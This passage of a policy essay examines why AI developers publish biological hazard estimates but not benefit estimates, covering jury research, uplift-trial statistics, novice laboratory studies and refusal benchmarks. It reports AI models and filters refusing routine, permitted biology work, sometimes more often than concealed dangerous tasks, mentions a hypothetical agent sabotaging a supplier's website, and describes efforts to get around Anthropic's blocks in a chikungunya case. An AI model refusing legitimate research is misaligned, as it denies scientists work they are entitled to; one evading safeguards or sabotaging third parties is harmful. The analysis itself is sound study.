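The result didn't surprise MacCoun, who pointed in a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, to the outrage over the Ford Pinto in the 1970s, when people learned that Ford had decided against an $11 safety change on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. The popular version of that story is partly wrong. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained in 1991 that Ford had prepared the memo for the federal car-safety regulator, and that it was about fires after rollovers in cars generally,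 not the Pinto's problem with rear-end collisions. But these details did little to help Ford's reputation, and an AI developer's lawyers might well worry about the same thing happening to their client.

In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how the trial presented the analysis. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that judges made fewer errors than jurors in assessing damages and were less inclined to think that any risk at all was unacceptable. Jurors made especially large errors in applying negligence rules when a loss was improbable but very big, which also describes an engineered pandemic.

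Lempert disputed the broader case against juries in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticising earlier research by Reid Hastie and Viscusi. That research held that jurors set punitive damages badly because they overestimate how predictable an accident was, and Lempert's subtitle called it a failed "social science case for change". The criticism doesn't directly refute the later experiments on cost-benefit analysis, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions about real juries from one group of studies.

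### Do the results apply to AI?

The experiments probably apply in part to AI. The most important difference is that the company in the car cases accepts a risk to life to save money, while an AI developer that estimates health benefits would be comparing possible deaths from misuse with lives that the model might save. Jurors may find this comparison easier to accept, although the plaintiff's lawyer would certainly point out that the developer also makes money from the release.

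The victims would also be different, since many would not be customers, which could make jurors angrier. A crime also adds another person to blame, which could help the developer. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger, but researchers could test this fairly easily by giving mock jurors an account of the same AI accident with one of four versions of the developer's records: no analysis, an analysis of hazard only, an analysis that also described benefit in words, and one that also estimated benefit in numbers.

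It isn't clear that an estimate of benefit would add much to a developer's legal risk, because companies already publish detailed evidence that their models have dangerous skills. After an attack, a lawyer could read a jury Anthropic's estimates of the chance of a catastrophic novel weapon and point out that the company kept selling its models. An estimate of benefit might hurt the company's defense by showing that it had decided some number of deaths was worth the gain, or help it by giving jurors a reason for the decision other than profit.

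Keeping an analysis out of a public report gives limited protection, since internal documents can be just as damaging in court. A company that acted on Viscusi's results would not do the calculation, or would discuss it only with its lawyers, whose advice is usually confidential.

### A federal proposal on liability

Congress may change these incentives. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law.

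The provision seems to fit accidents involving AI agents better than biological weapons. If an agent handling a laboratory's purchasing ignored an instruction and sabotaged a supplier's website, that would be an unintended action against a third party. But if a terrorist asked a model for help and got it, the model would be doing what its user intended, so the provision might not apply.

The effect of liability on reporting would depend on the legal standard. If developers had to pay for every unintended harm, however careful they had been, evidence of benefit would be no use as a defence. They would still have a private reason to compare expected damages with expected revenue, but revenue isn't the same as benefit to health. If a court could instead consider whether the developer had acted reasonably, evidence of the benefits that would be lost with a safer design would remain valuable.

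### Is fear of liability the reason?

The disclosure duties and the rules on advertising, devices, securities and defective products are law, although it is uncertain how courts will apply some of them to AI. The finding that jurors are hostile to cost-benefit analysis is experimental and concerns car companies. The idea that AI companies omit estimates of benefit because they fear lawsuits is conjecture, and OpenAI gave a different reason in 2023 for concentrating on risk.

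Companies' behaviour gives the conjecture mixed support. Anthropic introduced its risk-benefit determination a month after SB 53 took effect, and has since said that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". A lawyer mainly trying to avoid a repeat of the General Motors case would surely have advised against that phrase.

Anthropic gave no figure for the benefit. It may have been willing to say it had weighed risks and benefits but not to give a jury a number to start from, or it may have had no idea what the number was. The published documents don't show which explanation is right. Internal drafts or legal advice might, but companies have little reason to release them.

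Companies in other industries estimate benefit despite the risk of liability. Drug companies face many lawsuits over side effects, but they still run large trials to measure how well their drugs work, because regulators won't approve a new drug without that evidence. AI developers have no comparable requirement, so even a modest legal risk could deter them from publishing an estimate. If a law required one, they would probably find a way to write it that their lawyers could accept.

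## Why benefit is harder to measure than hazard

If asked to estimate benefit, an AI developer could reply that benefit is much harder to measure than hazard, and much of that argument is true. A safety test can sometimes give a clear answer with a few dozen people, while a convincing estimate of benefit might take hundreds of people and years. But most hazard tests now have the same problems, and developers publish the results anyway.

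### Ruling out harm takes fewer people than estimating benefit

Suppose a developer gives a model to 60 novices and asks them to do a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a weapon, and none completes it. A true success rate of 10% or more is then very hard to believe, because at 10% all 60 would fail only about 0.2% of the time. But the result doesn't prove that no novice could succeed, because at a true rate of 2% all 60 would still fail about 30% of the time.

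The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which 60 failures out of 60 would have only a 5% chance of happening. If the success rate is *p* and people succeed or fail independently, the bound is the solution to

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

which is *p* = 4.9%. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer with less work: divide three by the number of people, so 3/60 = 5%. (The three is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.)

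Drug-safety researchers use this rule when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but warns against concluding from zero events that a drug is safe. Readers should ask how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked. Similarly, some of the 60 novices might have succeeded with another month.

This test requires few resources because it doesn't need a control group. If nobody succeeds with the model, it hardly matters how people would have done without it.

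A claim of benefit does need a control group. Suppose 5% of junior researchers can get a difficult experiment to work within a month using their usual tools, and the developer wants to show that its model raises this to 10%. By the usual standards, a trial should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is then

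*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and set the two error rates. The 0.075 is the average of the two success rates, and the square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance. The result is (0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 435 people per group and 870 in total. With only 60 per group, the developer would expect three successes without the model and six with it, and chance could easily produce a gap that small.

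So the benefit trial needs more than 14 times as many people, mostly because it is designed to detect a smaller effect. A hazard trial would also need about 435 people per group to detect whether a model raises novices' success at the weapons task from 5% to 10%.

An upper bound of 5% isn't very reassuring when the possible harm is a pandemic. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 novices with no successes, and 0.1% would take 3,000. If three of the 60 novices complete the task, the upper bound rises to about 12%, and the developer then needs a control group to find out whether the model made any difference.

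Benefit trials can also be much smaller than 870 people. If the effect is large, such as a rise in success rate from 5% to 20%, about 76 people per group are enough. Measuring time instead of success can also reduce the number needed. If a protein design takes ten days on average, with a standard deviation of four days, a trial could detect a fall to eight days with about 63 people per group.

### What a trial of benefit would miss

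Even a large trial would show only whether more experiments worked, not whether people's health improved. One problem is that discoveries can take years to reach patients. In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI agents in its biology laboratory had discovered an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Even if it turns out to be as useful as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, patients may wait a long time to benefit. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA, but regulators didn't approve a treatment based on it until late 2023.

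The rest of the research process also limits the gain from speeding up one step. AI has made rapid progress in mathematics partly because checking an answer takes almost no effort. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

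Suppose a drug needs one year of design, two years of laboratory work and seven years of clinical trials. A model that cuts the design stage to one month makes that stage 12 times faster, but the drug arrives only 11 months sooner, about 9% off the ten-year total. If the hospitals that run clinical trials are already full, patients may gain nothing unless the new designs are also better.

Credit for a benefit is also hard to divide. A laboratory might use one AI model to read the literature, another to predict a protein's shape and a robot to run the experiments. If the project needed all three to succeed, each maker can claim the entire result, and adding up their claims would count the same benefit three times.

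In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials, and heard about a version of this problem. People add AI models to tools they already have, so the measured uplift depends on what the control group can use. One researcher gave the example of programmers, who had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. Developers can also change a model partway through a trial without telling anyone, so the researchers no longer know exactly what they tested.

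### Three studies of novices

Three recent studies compared novices who had AI models with novices who had the internet but no AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in a working laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks done on a computer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

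| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 57 biology novices | 10 Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience |
| Main task | grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus | eight sets of biology questions and design problems | get bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin |
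| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | about three days, with a second attempt |
| AI models | any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT o1 |
| Result with AI | 4 of 77 completed all three steps (5.2%) | accuracy of just over 17% | 4 of 5 finished, and tests confirmed proinsulin for 3 |
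| Result without AI | 5 of 76 completed all three steps (6.6%) | accuracy of about 5% | 3 of 5 finished, and tests confirmed proinsulin for 2 |

The trial by Hong and colleagues could have missed a real benefit from AI, so its headline result is not proof that AI didn't help. They chose the trial's size expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from about 6.6% to 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

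Hong and colleagues' other measurements mostly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group did so about six days earlier. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small negative effect is therefore still possible, but a very large benefit is unlikely for the models and people tested.

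In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy from 5% to 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the written questions, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did the longer coding tasks. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many of the tests, the models did better alone than novices did using them.

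The Los Alamos result depends on one person. Romero-Severson and colleagues also had experts help participants who got stuck, so some people in both groups didn't succeed entirely on their own. They present the study as a pilot and argue that watching how people use AI is at least as informative as counting successes. In early practice runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

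### Why the results differ

Luck doesn't fully explain the gap between the two larger studies, because the 3.4-fold improvement on the computer tasks exceeds the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks. The tasks were very different. A benchmark question is already written and contains all the relevant facts, whereas the people in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and do the work by hand. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy someone handling cells than to follow a written description.

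Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that the novices' failures were only partly due to clumsiness in carrying out good advice from the models. They re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces of DNA, but only 12 went on to make the correct products, which suggests that about four in five failed at the bench.

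However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the bench, a rate of 41%, which is about twice what it had seemed. The rate may still be lower for novices in general, since the people who got that far were probably more able than the rest. The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today might well find more uplift.

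Robots could also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. After the model corrected errors in its code, all three attempts worked. This is encouraging, but three attempts are too few to estimate reliability precisely, since a robot that succeeds only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time.

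### What hazard trials can show about benefit

The tasks in these trials are useful in themselves. Gene-therapy laboratories produce the same kind of virus that Hong and colleagues chose, and drug companies use bacteria to make insulin. Hong and colleagues also recorded how long people took and how many attempts they needed, which matters more to most laboratories than whether a complete beginner ever succeeds. A university that trains new biologists every year would be interested to know that learning to grow cells took six fewer days with AI.

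But most people who would use AI in medical research are trained scientists who can already grow cells and have colleagues to ask. They may gain less than novices because they don't need basic instructions, or more because they can spot bad advice more easily. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds mixed evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks and suggests that its size may depend on what users already know. So these trials can't show whether AI helps experts more or less than it helps novices.

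The control groups are also unsuited to measuring benefit. A laboratory choosing a model in late 2026 will compare candidates with the model it already has, whereas the novices in the control groups had no AI. In the Hong trial, the AI group used models without the safety classifiers that ordinary customers face.

A developer could fix these problems by recruiting working biologists and giving the control group last year's model. This wouldn't require a new kind of trial, since only seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers looked at misuse, and others covered fields such as medicine and software engineering. Recruitment may even be easier for benefit trials. Biologists' time is expensive, but they can volunteer, while researchers running a hazard trial have to use students or professionals in place of terrorists and hope they behave similarly.

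Without such trials, developers have mostly built better tests of useful skills. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks about interpreting raw data from routine experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan how to assemble and copy DNA, but acknowledges that it doesn't directly measure whether models improve results in the lab.

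OpenAI has also helped measure a real outcome, the cost of producing a protein. The technology site Stuff reported that OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design 36,000 experiments for a robotic laboratory, which cut that cost by 40%. The evidence of benefit would be stronger if a human team had used the same robots for the same number of experiments, because the difference between the two savings would show what GPT-5 had added.

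### Hazard tests are weak evidence too

Developers report on the risk of biological weapons even though they can measure little of that risk well. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop a biological weapon.

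One of their criticisms is that a high score is hard to interpret. A model that does badly on virology questions probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, because the questions leave out much of the real work. Hardly any of the tests covered physical skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory. Even the errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

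Ho and Berg also found some results impossible to interpret. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group as a sign of significant additional risk. That group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic didn't explain whether they could.

Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The evidence was weak, but it made the risk plausible, and Anthropic couldn't rule it out. They also thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than the other obstacles.

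Hazard testing used to be easier. While models scored below human experts, a developer could use a simple benchmark to argue that a model was unlikely to be much help to someone trying to cause harm. That argument no longer works because models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, as METR (2026) points out in its lessons from the Hong trial. Developers can still sometimes rule out a specific ability, but they now mostly have to estimate how much a model would help, which is the same difficult kind of question they would face in measuring benefit.

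*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which people with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without a model. Nobody carried out the plans, so specialists estimated each plan's chance of success without knowing which group had written it. The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift and confirmed it only for radiological plans. Amazon used the findings in decisions about safeguards and deployment. Specialists could grade plans for developing a vaccine in much the same way.

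Researchers have even estimated how a trial result would affect the risk of an epidemic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. They asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a repeat of the Hong trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others.

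These are rough guesses. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers about the outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. But a developer could get equally rough guesses about benefit by asking drug researchers how many more medicines would reach patients by 2036 if a trial showed that a model cut protein design time by a fifth.

### What the difficulty explains

A proper trial of either benefit or hazard takes too long to be ready by a model's launch day. METR writes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four frontier models came out while the Hong trial was running. For hazard, METR proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using simpler tests in between. That schedule would suit benefit trials just as well, and Anthropic could include their results in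 its periodic risk reports.

Money is less of a problem. According to METR, the Hong trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench questions. At the same cost per person, a trial with 870 people would cost about $11 million, a small sum compared with Anthropic's partnership with the Gates Foundation. METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than cost, because the Hong trial took four people more than a year.

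A better reason for caution is that people tend to expect too much from AI. Before seeing the results of the Hong trial, the median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks, about five times the true figure. A developer that asked experts to guess the benefit of its model might get similarly inflated estimates. Overestimating hazard usually leads to unnecessary safeguards, but overestimating benefit could make a dangerous release look worthwhile. This is a good reason to publish a cautious estimate, or to give it little weight in a release decision, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because readers would then have only the claims in the launch announcement.

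Benefit is hard to measure, which is why Anthropic can't say how many lives Mythos 5.1 will save. But Anthropic did publish a very wide estimate of the risk from novel weapons, so the difficulty doesn't explain why it published not even a very wide estimate of the benefits it weighed against that risk.

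## Scientists' criticism and the unreported cost of refusals

A developer that doesn't estimate a model's benefit also can't estimate how much benefit its safeguards prevent. Some biologists have begun to measure part of that loss by counting how often models refuse to help with legitimate work. Others think the problem starts with the words policymakers use for AI in biology.

### The "dual-use" label

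Lu and Lewis argued in *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025) that calling the technology "dual-use" steers policy towards risk and often obscures the benefits, even though the term covers good and bad uses equally. They reasoned that the label leads people to weigh total risk against total benefit, and then to ask how to reduce the worst risks while losing as little benefit as possible. People then consider benefit only as something a restriction might reduce, and nobody is responsible for producing it.

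Lu and Lewis give the example of new antibiotics, which companies often have too little financial incentive to develop. A safeguard that never blocked an antibiotic researcher would not change that. They want governments to fund such work directly, train people in both biology and computer science, and start projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. They accept that some hard choices between risk and benefit will remain, and want the public to help make them.

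Lu and Lewis also propose that governments monitor how people use AI in biology and look for areas where benefits could arrive sooner. This comes closest to filling the gap in model reports, but they describe it only briefly and don't say what governments should count. A health ministry might, for instance, track how many AI-designed antibiotics reach clinical trials and what delays the rest.

The claim about framing is plausible, but Lu and Lewis don't test it, for example by comparing policies that use different terms. The label also can't fully explain model reports, because Anthropic has described the same virus-shell result as both promising for gene therapy and a reason for restrictions. Even Lu and Lewis list uplift studies only as a form of red teaming and propose standard government benchmarks for risk but none for benefit, which may reflect a strong habit of measuring only risk.

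### Two benchmarks of refusals

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse more often when a request is riskier. The researchers wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, changing only the target within each set. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human growth-factor receptor (harmless), to a tuberculosis protein (borderline), or to a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates (dual-use). In May, they put all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had other AI models classify the answers.

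Models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, although the plausible range is 6 to 78 after accounting for the small number of models. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason, safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that standard filters produced the refusals, without the model reasoning about each case.

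A refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish a careful model from an overcautious one, so Weidener and colleagues also calculated a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching dual-use requests, which suggests that its lower score came mainly from refusing harmless requests more often.

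J is also flawed because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. A protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might be a treatment for it, so a model with a perfect J would be useless to someone developing antitoxins.

To check that models could refuse when they should, the researchers also wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts. Anthropic's four models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 refused them every time. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. These three would rank highly if models were judged only on how rarely they block research.

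*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks, most of which came with data files for the model to analyse. Fourteen experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 with a concealed danger. One routine task, which resembles work on antivenom, is to design short proteins that bind to a cobra toxin.

The researchers tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and tool-use software. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which can stop a request before the model reasons about it. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused only another 4%.

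Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the surface wording of a request. The better evidence for this is that the filters stopped many published analyses and let through many concealed dangers, whereas a filter that assessed the underlying biology should do the opposite. Wintermute and colleagues also point out that systems which refused more routine tasks refused more dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. This isn't conclusive, because a company that is more cautious in general would refuse more of both.

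But the gap is partly due to the design. Many of the routine tasks contain alarming vocabulary, while the experts avoided it when writing the dangerous ones. So the 74% isn't an estimate of how much ordinary biology a model refuses. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them.

Letting models use their own judgement didn't clearly solve the problem. When the researchers asked models to assess the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed dangers, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks, up from 4%. These figures come from a small sample because the filters still blocked many requests.

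These percentages can understate the damage refusals do in automated research. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a series of steps, one refusal can end the project. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of refusal, only about 60% of projects (0.95^10) will finish. In practice refusals probably cluster by topic, so more projects would finish, but most of the unfinished ones would be in a few laboratories working on pathogens or toxins.

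Both groups of researchers have some stake in the outcome. Weidener and colleagues work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, and most of the BioSecBench team whose employers are listed work at LatchBio or American Wetware, both involved in AI for biology. One of these researchers, Patrick Boyle, complained in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that "my daily experience is one of frustration" when using frontier AI for bioengineering. Neither group tested Fable 5, so their results can't show whether its safeguards are better or worse.

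### A refused question about patient samples

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), by the bioinformatician Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, describes a refusal in everyday work. Quick asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample. Laboratories use saponin with an enzyme that destroys the released human DNA, which makes it easier to sequence the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient. He wanted to know why the method works best with a lot of salt.

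Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, wrote a report that Quick graded at 75%. Four models with openly available weights also answered. The best reports from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both written at the maximum effort setting, each got 85%. At the "high" setting, which Opus 5 used, the open models scored between 60% and 75%. DeepSeek's 85% report cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for the one from Opus 5.

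This is one prompt with one grader, who also wrote the question, and Constantinides and Quick call it a single example. It doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses or whether open models are generally more willing to answer. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate in RefusalBench, and it comes from Moonshot, which also makes Kimi K3. Constantinides adds that Claude's refusals used to be erratic. In the same week, Claude declined to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short, fixed-length stretch of DNA) and freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

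The example does show that an estimate of the loss would have to account for what other models can provide. Quick could still get a decent report from Opus 5, so his loss was only the difference in value between that report and the one Opus 5.5 would have written, plus the trouble of switching. If he had asked a harder question that no other model could answer, he would have lost the whole value of the answer.

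### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic doesn't dispute that its safeguards block legitimate work. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company improved the filter. Anthropic thought the block was worth it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

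Anthropic also explains that a precise filter is difficult to build because beneficial research can resemble dangerous work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. The company therefore includes a safety margin, so the filter blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

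Anthropic's August update cut biology blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the filter on new examples. The improvement mostly helps students, healthcare professionals, and people who want to understand symptoms or laboratory results. The filter still blocked dual-use work, including molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

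That left an awkward gap between what Anthropic advertised and what it sold. In August, Anthropic published protein-design results that it credited to a combination of Mythos and Opus models, and noted that its most capable model blocked life-science research tasks at the time. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions.

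Anthropic's long-term answer is trusted access. The company was already exempting some manually vetted users from its filters in 2025, and its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

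Trusted access could recover much of the benefit lost to refusals, because a vetted hospital laboratory could get help with requests that a filter would otherwise block. It would do less for a student, a new company without a service agreement, or a scientist in a country the developer doesn't serve. How much it recovers depends on who applies, how many get access and how long they wait. A developer could publish figures on all three without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

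### The figures developers publish

Developers do release some numbers that bear on over-refusal, though they scatter them across product announcements and model reports.

| Published figure | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| About 85% fewer biology questions diverted from Fable 5 (Anthropic, August) | the filter blocks far fewer everyday questions | how many it blocked before and after, and who asked them |
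| Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on TroubleshootingBench, 48.44% and 63.46% (OpenAI, September) | the model refused about 15% of questions based on scientists' own protocols | what the filters on the released product would add |
| HealthBench score for Fable 5.1 with its filters on (Anthropic, September) | how well the public product handles conversations about health | the same test for laboratory research |
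| 10,000 subscriptions for scientists (Anthropic, August) | the size of the offer | what research the scientists could do with them |

The 15% is the difference between OpenAI's two scores, the higher of which counts refusals as correct answers.

None of these figures measures the research value of the blocked requests, and a count of requests can be a poor substitute. In an invented example, a filter blocks 10,000 requests a week, and a weaker model answers them instead. Students and patients send 9,000 of them and lose a minute on each. Drug researchers send the other 1,000 and lose an hour on each. If an update stops blocking 8,500 of the students' and patients' requests but none of the researchers', blocks fall by 85%, but the time lost falls by only 12%, from 1,150 hours to about 1,008.

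Even a measure of the time lost to refusals would miss the questions researchers never ask the model. Some researchers stop asking after a few refusals, and others choose a different model from the start. A drop in blocked requests could therefore mean that the filter has improved or that biologists have stopped using the model.

### Working scientists whose requests worried Anthropic

The strongest evidence for strict safeguards comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. All five involved regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, but doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

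| Research | Possible benefit | What Anthropic's safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| changing how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | better vaccines and treatments | blocked the initial requests for help with a grant application |
| adapting bird flu to mammals | earlier warning of a natural pandemic strain | kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| finding how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | weakened, safer viruses | allowed Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
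| building a collection of venom proteins and a system to optimise them | painkillers and antidepressants | mostly allowed it |
| redesigning toxins | new treatments | mostly allowed it |

The cases support Anthropic's argument that a filter can't reliably separate good research from bad. Its August post used a drug derived from snake venom to illustrate the benefits of such research, and a month later it included a project to develop painkillers from venom among its worrying cases. Anthropic's concern was often the context, such as a link to a military institute, a state research programme or a request to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

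Complaints about over-refusal can also be misleading. In the chikungunya case, developers serving the researchers described their efforts to get around the blocks as reducing over-refusal. A company that loosened its filters whenever users complained would sometimes help the people it most wanted to stop.

It is less clear how worrying the cases are. Anthropic withheld the names of scientists and institutions partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that the evidence couldn't establish any link to a weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Koblentz prefers the term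 "multi-use" because the same work can serve civilian, defensive and offensive purposes.

Even getting around the regional restrictions has an innocent explanation, since scientists everywhere want the best tools. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent threat.

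Other experts worry that there is too little protection. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases but pointed out, in a statement Gounder quotes, that the company had acted voluntarily. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years.

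A defender of strict filters could accept all the researchers' complaints and still think the price worth paying. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million biology requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. If each wrong block wastes ten minutes, the total is about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight people's work for a year. That is a small price for a real reduction in the chance of a pandemic. But if even a few of the blocked requests would have brought forward an important drug, the price could be many times higher. (The inputs are again invented, and Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.)

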